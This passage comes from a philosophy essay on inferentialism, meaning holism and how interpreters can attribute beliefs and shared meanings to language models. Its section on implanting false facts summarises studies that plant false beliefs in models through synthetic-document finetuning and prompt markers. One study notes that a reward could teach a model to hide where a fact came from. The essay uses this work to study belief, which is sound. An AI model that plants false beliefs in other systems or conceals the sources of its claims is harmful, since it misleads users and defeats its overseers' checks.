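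The argument relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving as the rule requires. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having made a claim that she must defend or give up. According to Sambrotta, training on feedback does not treat a model this way, because it only teaches the model which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta accepts that a chatbot can offer reasons and withdraw claims, but argues that it produces only simulated assertions, or "degenerate speech acts", because it cannot take responsibility for what it says.

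The premise about training is weaker than the one about responsibility. Training that adjusts probabilities could still produce a system that responds to reasons, just as a child can learn to respond to reasons through corrections that change her brain. Responsibility is harder to find in the assistant, because if the doctor persuades it that Mr Hall does not have measles, its weights stay the same, and it may repeat the diagnosis to one of the doctor's colleagues that afternoon.

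A defender can answer that the withdrawal stays in the transcript, so the doctor can keep score for that conversation. Chalmers thinks a conversation is the kind of thing we are talking to when we talk to an AI system. Keeping a single score for the Assistant across all its conversations would work less well, because what is said in one conversation isn't available in the others.

The assistant may instead speak for someone else, as a press officer speaks for a company. Sambrotta rejects this for ordinary chatbots because nobody identifiable is responsible for what they say. That objection does not apply when a hospital adopts the assistant's reports as its own, since the hospital is identifiable. But the score would then be a record of the hospital's commitments, and an interpreter could learn nothing from it about what the assistant believes.

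Leighton defends a more permissive view in *Do LLMs Speak?*. He distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. When a model says Paris is the capital of France, its answer supports "Paris is in France" and rules out "Lyon is the capital", and the model adjusts when someone corrects it. Leighton thinks this is enough to take part in language, even though a model does not treat its claims as commitments others can hold it to account for.

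He and Sambrotta agree that models do not own commitments. They disagree mainly about how much can be done without them, which depends on what an interpreter wants to know. Someone who wants to know what the assistant means by "measles" can learn a great deal from which objections make it withdraw the diagnosis. An auditor looking for lies needs more, because lying requires an assertion. If Sambrotta is right, the assistant could at most simulate a lie, though that would mislead a nurse just as badly.

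The objection also relies on Brandom's account of commitment, which he compares to obligation. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. If Laurier is right, it is less clear that a system must be able to bear responsibility to count as committed to a claim.

### Implanting a false fact

A model that believes a sentence should draw at least some of its consequences, whatever gives the sentence its meaning. Researchers can test this by making a model accept a false claim and checking what else changes.

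Earlier studies usually altered a single association. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes a case from the RippleEdits benchmark in which researchers change who a model says is the musician Prince's sibling. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new sibling when asked who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is, since Prince founded the label, and its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

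Models often fail such tests. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada M., 2026) used rules from a database of facts to generate questions about what each edit implied. Models edited with popular methods, including the one used in the Eiffel Tower example, did up to 24 per cent worse on these questions than on the edited facts.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant whole stories in a model. In one, cakes should be baked at 450 °F, about 100 degrees hotter than usual. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They compared this method, *synthetic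 document finetuning*, with editing the model's weights directly and with the most effective of 20 prompts.

The researchers tested for the false claim indirectly, by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually applied the false claims, except the most absurd ones, but direct editing worked poorly.

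In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. When the documents only paraphrased one description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with more diverse documents, but much worse on indirect ones. A model can therefore learn to assert a sentence without learning much of its inferential role, so an interpreter who asks only the direct question will overestimate how much of that role the model has learned.

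Some of the apparent inferences may have come directly from the training text, which included possible implications of each claim. There was good reason to include them, because a claim's consequences depend on what else is true. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a year on Earth might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Harman distinguished what a claim implies from what a person should infer, since someone who notices an absurd consequence may do better to give up the claim. Likewise, a model that fails to draw an expected consequence could have kept the implanted claim and changed something else, as a physicist can when a prediction fails.

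Researchers then challenged the claims by telling the models that they had been trained on something false and asking them to answer from first principles. The models trained on documents mostly kept the implanted claims, while the prompted models often dropped them. Models told to pretend a claim was true also did much worse when asked to scrutinise it. This counts against the view that the trained models were only pretending.

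The models' commitments were not always consistent. The model that learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A scorekeeper would record two incompatible commitments. On Harman and Block's version, the sentence stating the law has one role in solving problems and another in criticism, and an interpreter who saw only one of these tasks would attribute the wrong belief for the other.

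### Giving the model a fact in its prompt

Training a model separately for each claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead tried to make one model believe any fact they placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on facts it had never seen.

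In one example, the fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers asked the model which national capital in North America was the highest, and had it plan a trip to Canada's capital. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source.

On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the trained model used the fact in causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as models trained separately on it. It gave in more easily when a user twice insisted that it was wrong.

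The researchers then rewarded the model for relying on a fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the rates further on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward could have taught the model to hide its source without changing how much it believed the fact. They also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the model's activations. These words appeared about as rarely for false facts between the markers as for true ones, which suggests the model was not privately rejecting the false facts.

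Their standard suits the dispositional version of inferentialism better than Brandom's. A person who has learned a fact from a textbook can cite the book when challenged, which helps establish that she is entitled to the claim. The trained model sometimes invented supporting authorities instead. Its inferences became more like a believer's, but it became worse at giving its actual reasons.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that telling whether a model has accepted an implanted fact is much the same problem as telling what any other model believes. This limits the use of implanted facts for checking other methods of detecting beliefs, even though the researchers know what they tried to implant.

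An interpreter also has to decide whether an implanted fact changed the model's beliefs or the meanings of its words. The model that recommends baking cakes at 450 °F presumably still believes that cakes contain flour and are good for birthdays, so it is natural to say it has a false belief about cakes. If a model placed New York in the Himalayas and went on to describe its monasteries and yak herders, the interpreter might wonder whether "New York" still named the same city. An inferentialist who counts every inference towards a word's meaning would have to say that both "cake" and "New York" had changed meaning, and that the changes differed only in degree.

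## The objection that holism leaves no shared meaning

Suppose two models, A and B, agree about measles on every point but one. A correctly accepts that the measles vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, and B denies it. If every inference counts towards a word's meaning, A and B do not mean the same thing by "measles".

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the reasoning that leads to this result. With its last step spelled out, it goes like this:

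1. Some of the inferences a speaker makes with a word help to fix its meaning.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix its meaning from the rest.
3. So all of them fix its meaning.
4. So any difference in the inferences two speakers make is a difference in what they mean.

Fodor and Lepore find the conclusion outlandish. Inferentialists accept the first step by definition, and most philosophers at the time thought Quine had established the second.

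### Analytic and synthetic sentences

A sentence is *analytic* if it is true solely because of what its words mean, like "Every bachelor is unmarried". It is *synthetic* if its truth also depends on how the world is, like "Some bachelors own dogs". An inferentialist who accepted this distinction could say that only analytic inferences fix meaning. A and B could then mean the same thing by "measles", because nobody thinks it is true by definition that the vaccine contains a live virus.

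Quine argued in 1951 that philosophers had explained the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences only circularly. To say which sentences are true because of their meaning, we need to know which expressions mean the same, and the available accounts of sameness of meaning relied on analyticity. He also thought that people could give up any sentence if they changed enough of their other beliefs. A doctor in 1850 might have said that measles involves a rash by definition. Doctors now recognise measles without a rash in some patients with weak immune systems. We could say that they discovered something about measles or that they changed what the word means, and Quine saw no principled way to choose.

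### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if Quine was right, it doesn't follow that every inference fixes meaning. Fodor and Lepore admit that this step is a slippery slope argument, and that such arguments often lead from true premises to false conclusions. For example, no exact height separates hills from mountains, but it doesn't follow that every hill is a mountain.

The comparison with hills is not quite fair, because Fodor and Lepore say that "unprincipled" means more than "vague". Hills and mountains differ in height, but if two inferences did not differ in any way that mattered to meaning, it would be arbitrary to count one and ignore the other. Quine's argument about circular definitions does not show that inferences never differ in such a way. Medical students, for example, learn that measles is an infection before they learn how the vaccine works, and they would find the first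 belief much harder to give up. An inferentialist could try to use differences like these to decide which inferences count.

Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, argues that if Quine is supposed to have shown that no sentence is true because of its meaning, Fodor and Lepore can't consistently agree, since they think words have definite meanings. If "measles" means the same as "rubeola", another name for the disease, then "Anyone with rubeola has measles" is true because of what the words mean, together with logic. Quine could resist this argument because he doubted that there are definite facts about sameness of meaning.

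Fodor and Lepore later took Quine to have shown instead that a speaker doesn't have to accept any particular inference to mean what she does. This claim contradicts the first step of the argument for holism and would immediately refute inferentialism, but Boghossian complains that Fodor and Lepore just assume inferentialism is false.

The last step, from "all inferences fix meaning" to "any difference in inference is a difference in meaning", also needs another premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that different sets of inferences might determine the same meaning. Similarly, every vote helps determine who wins an election, but changing one vote usually doesn't change the winner. So Gilbert Harman's remark that what our words mean "depends on everything we believe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*) could be true even if A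 and B meant the same by "measles".

The last step follows if a word's meaning is the whole set of inferences a speaker makes with it. Holists who deny this avoid the conclusion, but they then have to explain how inferences determine meanings, just as election rules specify how votes determine a winner.

### Life without shared meanings

If we accept all four steps, A and B do not agree when they both read Mr Hall's notes and write "This patient has measles", because "measles" has a different role for each of them. The difference also spreads to other words. "Virus" is connected to "measles", "infection" to "virus", and "patient" to "infection", so A and B share no meanings at all.

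A and B don't disagree about the vaccine either. To disagree, they would need one claim that A accepts and B rejects, but "The measles vaccine contains a live virus" expresses a different claim for each. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, observes that agreement is then almost as hard to explain as disagreement. B might not even be mistaken, because if its denial helps to fix what it means by "vaccine", a holist seems committed to saying that the denial is true in B's own language.

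Suppose B's developers retrain it, and it starts to accept the sentence. We would normally say that they corrected an error. On the strict holist view, B has switched to a different set of meanings, so the claim it accepts now is not the one it rejected before. An auditor who compared B's error rates before and after the update would be comparing answers to different questions.

The objection applies even to a single inference. If the assistant works out for the first time that Mr Hall may have infected the children's ward, it gains a new belief about him, so under holism its words change meaning between the premises and the conclusion. The inference would then be invalid because of the shift in meaning. The same fault occurs if someone says of a man fishing on a river bank, "He is at the bank, and banks lend money, so he is somewhere that lends money", because "bank" changes meaning partway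 through.

A nurse who reads the assistant's report will have many beliefs about measles that the assistant lacks, such as that her sister caught it in 1988. She and the assistant could understand each other perfectly only if they shared all their beliefs, and then the assistant would have nothing to tell her.

Finally, holism would rule out useful generalisations about believers. "Anyone who believes that a patient has measles, and wants to protect the others, will try to keep him away from them" is supposed to cover doctors, nurses and perhaps language models. If no two of them can share the belief, it covers at most one believer, and only until she learns something new. An interpreter would also have no acceptable translation of what someone else says, whereas Quine worried that she would have too many.

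### The brown cow

Fodor and Lepore's other objection, about inferring "dangerous" from "brown cow", concerns a single speaker. It relies on the principle that language is *compositional*, that is, that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how grammar combines them. Compositionality would explain how people understand new sentences, and why anyone who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary".

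The inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal" fits the principle, because cows are animals, but the inference to "dangerous" does not seem to.

Field proposed describing inferential roles with probabilities, but Fodor and Lepore argue that this does not help. The table gives invented figures for two farms. Each farm has 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and 10 of the cows are among the brown things.

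| | First farm | Second farm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cows | 9 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 |
| Dangerous brown things | 9 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 |
| Dangerous brown cows | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the second farm, the dangerous cows are white and the dangerous brown things are dogs. On either farm, a farmer who knew all this would have a credence of 0.009 that a given cow was dangerous, and the same credence for a given brown thing. But her credence that a brown cow was dangerous would be 0.9 on the first farm and 0 on the second, so it cannot be calculated from the other two numbers.

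Block replies that the role of "cow" contains much more than the 0.009. It also includes how likely a cow is to be dangerous if it is brown, which is 0.9 on one farm and 0 on the other. If we count "dangerous if brown" as part of the role of "cow", the role of "brown cow" does follow from the roles of its parts. Fodor and Lepore think it would be mad to count this inference, because "Brown cows are dangerous" would become analytic for the farmer. Block answers that they are now just rejecting holism, so the argument about composition gives no new reason to reject it.

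Block's reply satisfies compositionality, but it achieves less than people wanted from the principle. He suggests treating a word's meaning as the set of inferential roles of all the sentences that contain it, so the role of "The cow on the measles ward is brown" is already part of the meaning of "cow". This doesn't explain how a person or a model that has met a limited number of sentences can understand this one. Block accepts that a separate psychological theory would have to explain that.

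Brandom gives up compositionality but keeps a weaker principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the meanings of simpler expressions determine the meanings of expressions at the next level of complexity, even if a phrase's parts alone don't determine its meaning. That might be enough to explain how people learn a language. But theories that start from what words refer to have so far explained more about how sentences work, which is a reason to prefer them unless holism has other advantages.

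Fodor and Lepore conclude that philosophers can't combine inferentialism, compositionality and Quine's rejection of analytic truths. They refuse to give up compositionality, so they think either Quine was wrong or meaning is not inferential role. They don't say which, but they describe an alternative to inferentialism on which a word gets its meaning from its connection to things in the world. For example, "dog" might mean *dog* because dogs cause people to say it.

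This alternative, *atomism*, would let A and B share a meaning whatever else they believed. But it has trouble explaining mistakes. If heat rashes sometimes cause the clinical assistant to write "measles", an atomist has to explain why the word doesn't mean *measles or heat rash*, which would make those uses correct. Proposals include counting only uses in good conditions or only uses during learning, but atomists don't agree on which is best. Atomism also has trouble with words like "unless", because it is hard to identify what would have to cause someone to say them.

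### Mrs T

Fodor and Lepore say that if atomism is right, a language could apparently have a word for dogs and no other words. A real case makes a similar claim about beliefs hard to accept.

Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics keenly when she was young, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, and she no longer knew what assassination or death was.

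Nearly everyone Stich asked said that by then Mrs T did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. Her words still had the right history, since she had learned the name "McKinley" from people who were talking about the president, and her sentence was still true in English. But she had lost the other beliefs she needed in order to believe it.

Stich used the case against theories that identify a belief by its *causal potential*, which includes what it would lead to in combination with other beliefs, even ones the person doesn't have. He imagined beliefs as sentences on a tiny screen in the head, with Mrs T's illness erasing them until little but "McKinley was assassinated" was left. If someone had restored the rest, that sentence would again have led her to conclude that McKinley was dead. Its causal potential had not changed, so these theories imply that she still had the belief.

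A small language model could be in a similar state. Suppose developers train one only to finish hospital letters, and it writes "This patient has measles" when the notes support that diagnosis. It answers at random when asked whether measles is an illness or whether the patient is well. By Stich's standard, it does not believe that the patient has measles, however accurate its letters are. If we add a page from a medical textbook to its prompt and it then answers correctly, a defender of a theory based on causal potential could say that it had the belief all along. It seems more natural to say that the page gave it enough other information to have the belief.

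Large models usually know a lot about measles, so an interpreter is more likely to find that only some of the related beliefs seem to be missing. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single description could state an implanted claim but often failed to apply it. An interpreter should still be careful about concluding that the other beliefs are missing. Unlike Mrs T, who had forgotten what death was, a model that fails one question may answer correctly when the question is reworded.

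Mrs T's case is good evidence for attitude holism, the view that an interpreter can attribute one belief only together with others, but it is also evidence against the strict view that any difference in belief changes every meaning. Early on, she forgot where she had left her knitting, and it is implausible that this changed what she believed about McKinley. In his next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich says that her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated, with no single point at which it stopped being that belief.

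Another of Stich's cases raises a doubt about whether we can state a believer's content at all. He imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen is very different from ours. When one of them says that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen, people tend to say that she both does and doesn't share our belief. We may have no sentence that expresses her more theoretical beliefs. Stich concludes only that we can't yet express such beliefs, not that they are neither true nor false. A model trained on protein structures could likewise have states that we can't describe with a sentence of the form "It believes that ...".

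All these verdicts rest on intuition, which Stich himself regards as fallible and easy to influence. They show how people use the word "believe", but he left open whether the word refers to anything real.

### Counting only some inferences

*Molecularists* accept that inferences fix meaning but say that only a small group of inferences fixes the meaning of each word. If the group for "measles" includes the inference to "viral infection" but nothing about how the vaccine works, then A and B mean the same thing by "measles" and disagree about the vaccine, as most people would have said before hearing the argument.

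Choosing the group of inferences is difficult. Block points out that the inferences philosophers have traditionally called analytic are too few to distinguish one word from another. A cat is a grown-up kitten and a dog is a grown-up puppy, but we can't use that pattern to distinguish "cat" from "dog". Measles and mumps also share a description, since both are infectious diseases caused by viruses. To distinguish them, a molecularist has to include something like the rash, which some measles patients never get.

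Boghossian has a good answer to the problem of the missing rash, which is that an inference can help to fix meaning without being correct. A theory might require anyone who means *measles* by "measles" to be ready to infer that the patient will get a rash, even though some patients won't. Whether the inference is correct depends on measles, not on the speaker's readiness to make it. This also answers the worry that B's denial has to be true in its own language, since a belief can help to fix what B means and still be false.

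Molecularists still have to say which inferences determine a word's meaning, and Boghossian admitted in 1993 that nobody had come close. Any list also risks being too strict. Burge's patient thought arthritis could spread to his thigh, which contradicts part of the dictionary definition, yet he still seemed to have a false belief about arthritis. An interpreter can use a short list of inferences to test whether a model understands "measles", but a model that gets one of them wrong may still mean measles by the word.

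### Adding what words refer to

Block's own reply divides meaning into two factors. The first, *narrow content*, depends only on what goes on inside the speaker, and he allows it to be holistic. The second is what the speaker's words refer to and the conditions under which her sentences are true. A and B then have different narrow contents but refer to the same vaccine, so one's claim about it is true and the other's is false. When B's developers correct it, B comes to accept the same claim it used to reject.

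Each factor has its own use. When a racing announcer says that a horse called Bigbucks has won, listeners learn who won without needing to know how the announcer thinks of the horse. But suppose the clinical assistant does not realise that Mr Hall is the man in bed 6, so it recommends isolating Mr Hall but lets the man in bed 6 eat with everyone else. "Mr Hall has measles" and "The man in bed 6 has measles" are about the same person, so we need the difference in narrow content to explain why the assistant accepts only one of them.

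Narrow content also gives Block a reply to the claim that holists must treat all of a speaker's beliefs as analytic, or true because of their meaning. He imagines a double of himself on a planet where the man called "Feynman" is a fraud who gets his ideas from someone else. Both Blocks say "Feynman was a genius" with the same narrow content, but only one says something true. Narrow content is therefore neither true nor false by itself, so it can't be analytic.

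According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore's main worry about this theory is that nothing seems to hold the two factors together. If they are independent, a word could have the same inferential role as "water" but refer to the number four. A defender can rule this out by appealing to causes in the world, but then she has to solve the atomist's problem with mistakes. For a text-only model, she also has to defend the claim that its words inherit their reference from ours.

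The two-factor theory also makes it hard to generalise about behaviour. It explains what the assistant does about bed 6 in terms of narrow content, which no two believers share. Aydede (1993) argues in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* that theories of narrow content based on causal role are either destructively holistic or unable to specify when two people have the same content. I think the two-factor theory explains how A and B can disagree, but not yet how they could act alike because they believe the same thing.

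### What speakers ought to infer

On Brandom's version of inferentialism, meaning depends on what speakers ought to infer. A and B both ought to infer from "This is measles vaccine" that the syringe contains a live virus, so they can mean the same thing by the words even though B is wrong.

Brandom also thinks that a speaker can report someone else's claim in the reporter's own terms. Suppose B says that the injection in the blue tray is safe for a girl with a weak immune system. The girl's doctor knows it is the measles vaccine, which such patients usually should not have because it contains live virus. The doctor can tell a colleague, "B claims of a live vaccine that it is safe for her." B would reject this description, but the colleague learns from it what B's claim amounts to if the doctor is right about the vaccine. For Brandom, people communicate by keeping score of what a claim implies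 given each person's beliefs, and they don't need to make all the same inferences.

This suits a doctor who wants to know whether to act on B's advice, but it is less useful for predicting what B will do next. B will keep recommending the injection because B does not think of it as a live vaccine. To explain that, an interpreter has to describe what B actually infers, which again raises the problem of comparing inferences.

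Norms may also be less stable than they appear. If a speaker ought to make every inference that leads from truth to truth, then the inferences we ought to make about gold change with its price. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, we ought to infer that an ounce of gold costs less than an ounce of platinum when that is so, but not after gold becomes more expensive. The meaning of "gold" should not change with its price. A community could set the standard instead, but it would have to choose between its experts and its majority, and a standard set by experts could change as they learn. Brandom's reply also doesn't help with a model that isn't answerable to norms, which is how Sambrotta regards chatbots.

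### What the occasion requires

Akeel Bilgrami, another philosopher who defends holism, accepts that no two people share the meaning of a word if we count everything they believe. He argues that we never need to count everything. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that you both think sugar is sweet, but your beliefs about the history of the sugar trade don't matter. Bilgrami calls the content that depends only on the relevant beliefs *local*, and thinks we use it to communicate and to explain what people do.

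Suppose a nurse asks A and B whether Mr Hall can share a room. The answer depends on the facts that measles spreads through the air and that his roommate could catch it, not on how the vaccine works. A and B agree on those facts, so on this occasion they can have the same belief about Mr Hall and recommend a separate room for the same reason. This restores at least some generalisations about what believers do.

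Stich's example of an eight-year-old who says "E = mc²" also shows that what we count as belief can depend heavily on the occasion. In one version, two quiz show producers want a question that a girl called Alice will get wrong, and one warns the other not to ask about Einstein's equation because she knows that E = mc². That is natural to say when Alice only has to give the answer. If she had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would be much less willing to say that she knew or believed it. An auditor who attributes a belief to an AI system should therefore state the purpose of the attribution. "The assistant believes that Mr Hall has measles" may be good enough for predicting what it will write in his discharge letter, but not for deciding whether to let it manage an outbreak.

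Local content is least helpful where A and B disagree. If the nurse asks whether the girl with a weak immune system can have the vaccine, A warns against it and B recommends it. The fact they disagree about is now the most relevant one, so their local contents seem to differ too. Bilgrami avoids this by leaving the disputed point out of the local content. A and B can then disagree about a shared content, but it no longer explains why they give the nurse opposite advice.

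Shared mistakes cause the reverse problem. Suppose the nurse and the assistant are deciding what to prescribe, and both believe that antibiotics cure measles. The belief is relevant and they share it, so it helps to fix what "measles" means in their conversation. Bilgrami then seems forced to say that the belief is true in that conversation, although antibiotics will do nothing to the virus. He could borrow Boghossian's point that a belief can help to fix a meaning and still be false, but he would then need something other than their shared beliefs to make it false.

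## Comparing meanings by similarity between networks

Models A and B disagree about whether the measles vaccine contains a live virus, but they agree about nearly everything else to do with measles. One reply to the argument that holism leaves them with no shared meaning is that they only need to mean very similar things by "measles". Researchers can now try to measure such similarities by directly comparing the internal states of two networks.

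### Whether similar meanings are enough

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, doubt that similarity of meaning can replace sameness of meaning. "Nixon is dead" is true if the man it names has the property that "is dead" stands for. If "is dead" could stand for anything similar to being dead, it might stand for being in a coma on one's deathbed, and the sentence could then be true of a living man. Relying on similarity causes the same problem in explanations of behaviour. A woman who wants a diamond will go to a shop she believes sells diamonds, but perhaps not to one she believes sells something similar.

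They also point out that things are always similar in some respect. A and B may diagnose measles in the same way but differ on whom they would vaccinate, and a nurse could not tell from a single figure for how similar their meanings are which kind of advice she could rely on.

These are good reasons not to replace sameness of meaning with similarity everywhere, but an interpreter can still use similarity as evidence of sameness. Someone may translate the French "chat" as "cat" because no other English word is as close, and then take the two words to apply to the same animals.

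### Positions in a network's activation space

In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's *activation space*. If a layer has three units, their activity levels at any moment are three numbers, which fix a point in a three-dimensional space. Nearby points represent similar things. Churchland illustrated the idea with a three-dimensional space for faces, though he thought people probably use at least twenty dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) say in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that such a view would explain why people mostly agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

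Fodor and Lepore replied that two positions can be compared only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. Suppose one dimension of the space for faces is the width of the nose. If another network used the person's weight instead, the same three numbers would describe a different face. To compare the two networks' concepts, we would first need to know what each network's dimensions mean, which is the original problem again.

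Two speakers' conceptual spaces might also have different numbers of dimensions. You might place Nebraska about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while your neighbour has never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that your neighbour's lacks, and Churchland's account contains no rule for how much this matters to the similarity of the two concepts.

### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

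Laakso and Cottrell suggested ignoring the dimensions and comparing only the distances between points. They show both networks the same stimuli and record the activations each produces. With *m* stimuli, each network has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances between pairs of points. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, shifting or enlarging one of the spaces does not change the result.

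Here are invented distances for three concepts in models A, B and a third model, C.

| Pair of words | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "measles" and "rubella" | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| "measles" and "broken leg" | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| "rubella" and "broken leg" | 5 | 10 | 3 |

A's distances average 4, and differ from that average by −2, 1 and 1. B's differ from their average by −4, 2 and 2. To get the correlation, we multiply the matching differences, add the results, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. This gives (8 + 2 + 2)/√(6 × 24) = 1, so A and B arrange the three concepts the same way, although B's space is twice as large. C's differences are 1, 1 and −2, so its correlation with A is (−2 + 1 − 2)/√(6 × 6) = −0.5. Three distances are far too few for a serious comparison, but a thousand words would give 499,500 distances.

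Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories, such as red and green. They wrote the light measurements in four different numerical codes, as if the networks were species with different sense organs. Correlations between networks that used the same code were above 0.87. Correlations between networks that used different codes were above 0.8 for three of the codes and somewhat lower for the fourth.

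This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two of the codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training and all the networks had learned the same five labels. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 internal units had an average correlation of 0.934 when they used the same code, but only about 0.3 when they used different codes. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

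Fodor and Lepore objected that the method compares patterns of activity, and that similar patterns need not have similar contents. In their example, two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. If we compared only the dimensions they share, we would wrongly conclude that they had the same concept. This is a problem for Churchland's later suggestion of fitting a smaller space inside a larger one. It is less of a problem for a method that measures distances using every unit, because someone who thinks rocks are lively would probably place them closer to animals. But Fodor and Lepore are right that somebody has to show that distances between activations reflect differences in content.

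Neuroscientists compare brains and networks in a similar way. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced the method in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to connect brain recordings with computer models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how the systems work.

### What larger models show

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argued that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer internal representations work well for all of them, so more general models have less room to differ.

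Huh and colleagues found each item's nearest neighbours in two networks and calculated what proportion of them the networks shared, rather than comparing all the distances. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on the widest range of tasks were the most alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The models matched to the extent that pictures that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference.

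Later work suggests that the measures produced some of the convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many measures give higher scores to networks with more units per layer, even if the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher when researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items went together and measured the scores that chance would produce. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

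If each of 1,001 items has 10 neighbours, two unrelated networks will share about 1 per cent of those neighbours by chance, so a score well below 1 can still reflect real agreement. But the lack of agreement about distances counts against Laakso and Cottrell's method, which depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this result, reporting that relations between items converge across the whole space, not just among neighbours. It also finds much weaker convergence on measures that require distances to match.

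*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. On a widely used measure of similarity, untrained language models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made them less alike. It concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared designs and data, and is not evidence of a common model of reality. The comparison doesn't prove this, because trained models could be alike for a different reason than untrained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity has to come from their design and the text that researchers give them. The measure is also one that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in networks with large layers.

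### Translating without paired examples

All these comparisons assume we already know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other, but a radical interpreter would have to work that out. Suppose C uses ordinary words in a secret code. If we translate C's "measles" as A's "broken leg", and C's "rubella" and "broken leg" as A's two diseases, then C's distance of 3 corresponds to A's distance of 2, and C's two 6s correspond to A's two 5s. The correlation rises from −0.5 to 1. We have used the pattern of distances to find a possible translation manual without anyone knowing both languages.

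Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something like this on a large scale. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a whole passage. They gave two models a million short passages each from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, with no passage given to both. They then trained a third network, vec2vec, to translate one model's embeddings into the other's.

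Vec2vec's training data never included the same passage embedded by both models, so it had to learn from indirect requirements. Another network had to be unable to distinguish its translations from the second model's own embeddings. Translating an embedding there and back had to return roughly the original, and translation had to preserve the relations between passages. For one pair of models, dropping either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to about zero.

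To test vec2vec, the researchers translated one model's embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidate embeddings from the second model was the one for the same passage. For models built on different base networks, it was between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. Some models built on the same base network were so similar that the untranslated embedding matched the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time, so success with those pairs shows little about how well vec2vec translates.

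The results were much worse on patient records, which are more relevant to the clinical assistant. Accuracy ranged from 1 to 60 per cent across pairs of models with different base networks. Results for a model trained partly on images also varied, from about zero to 72 per cent. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

This result is still striking for radical translation, because Quine's linguist had to start with sentences that people accept or reject depending on what is in view, and vec2vec did not. But it helped that both models had learned from human writing and that both sets of passages came from one source. A linguist can't be sure that the people she studies talk about the same things she does, in the same proportions.

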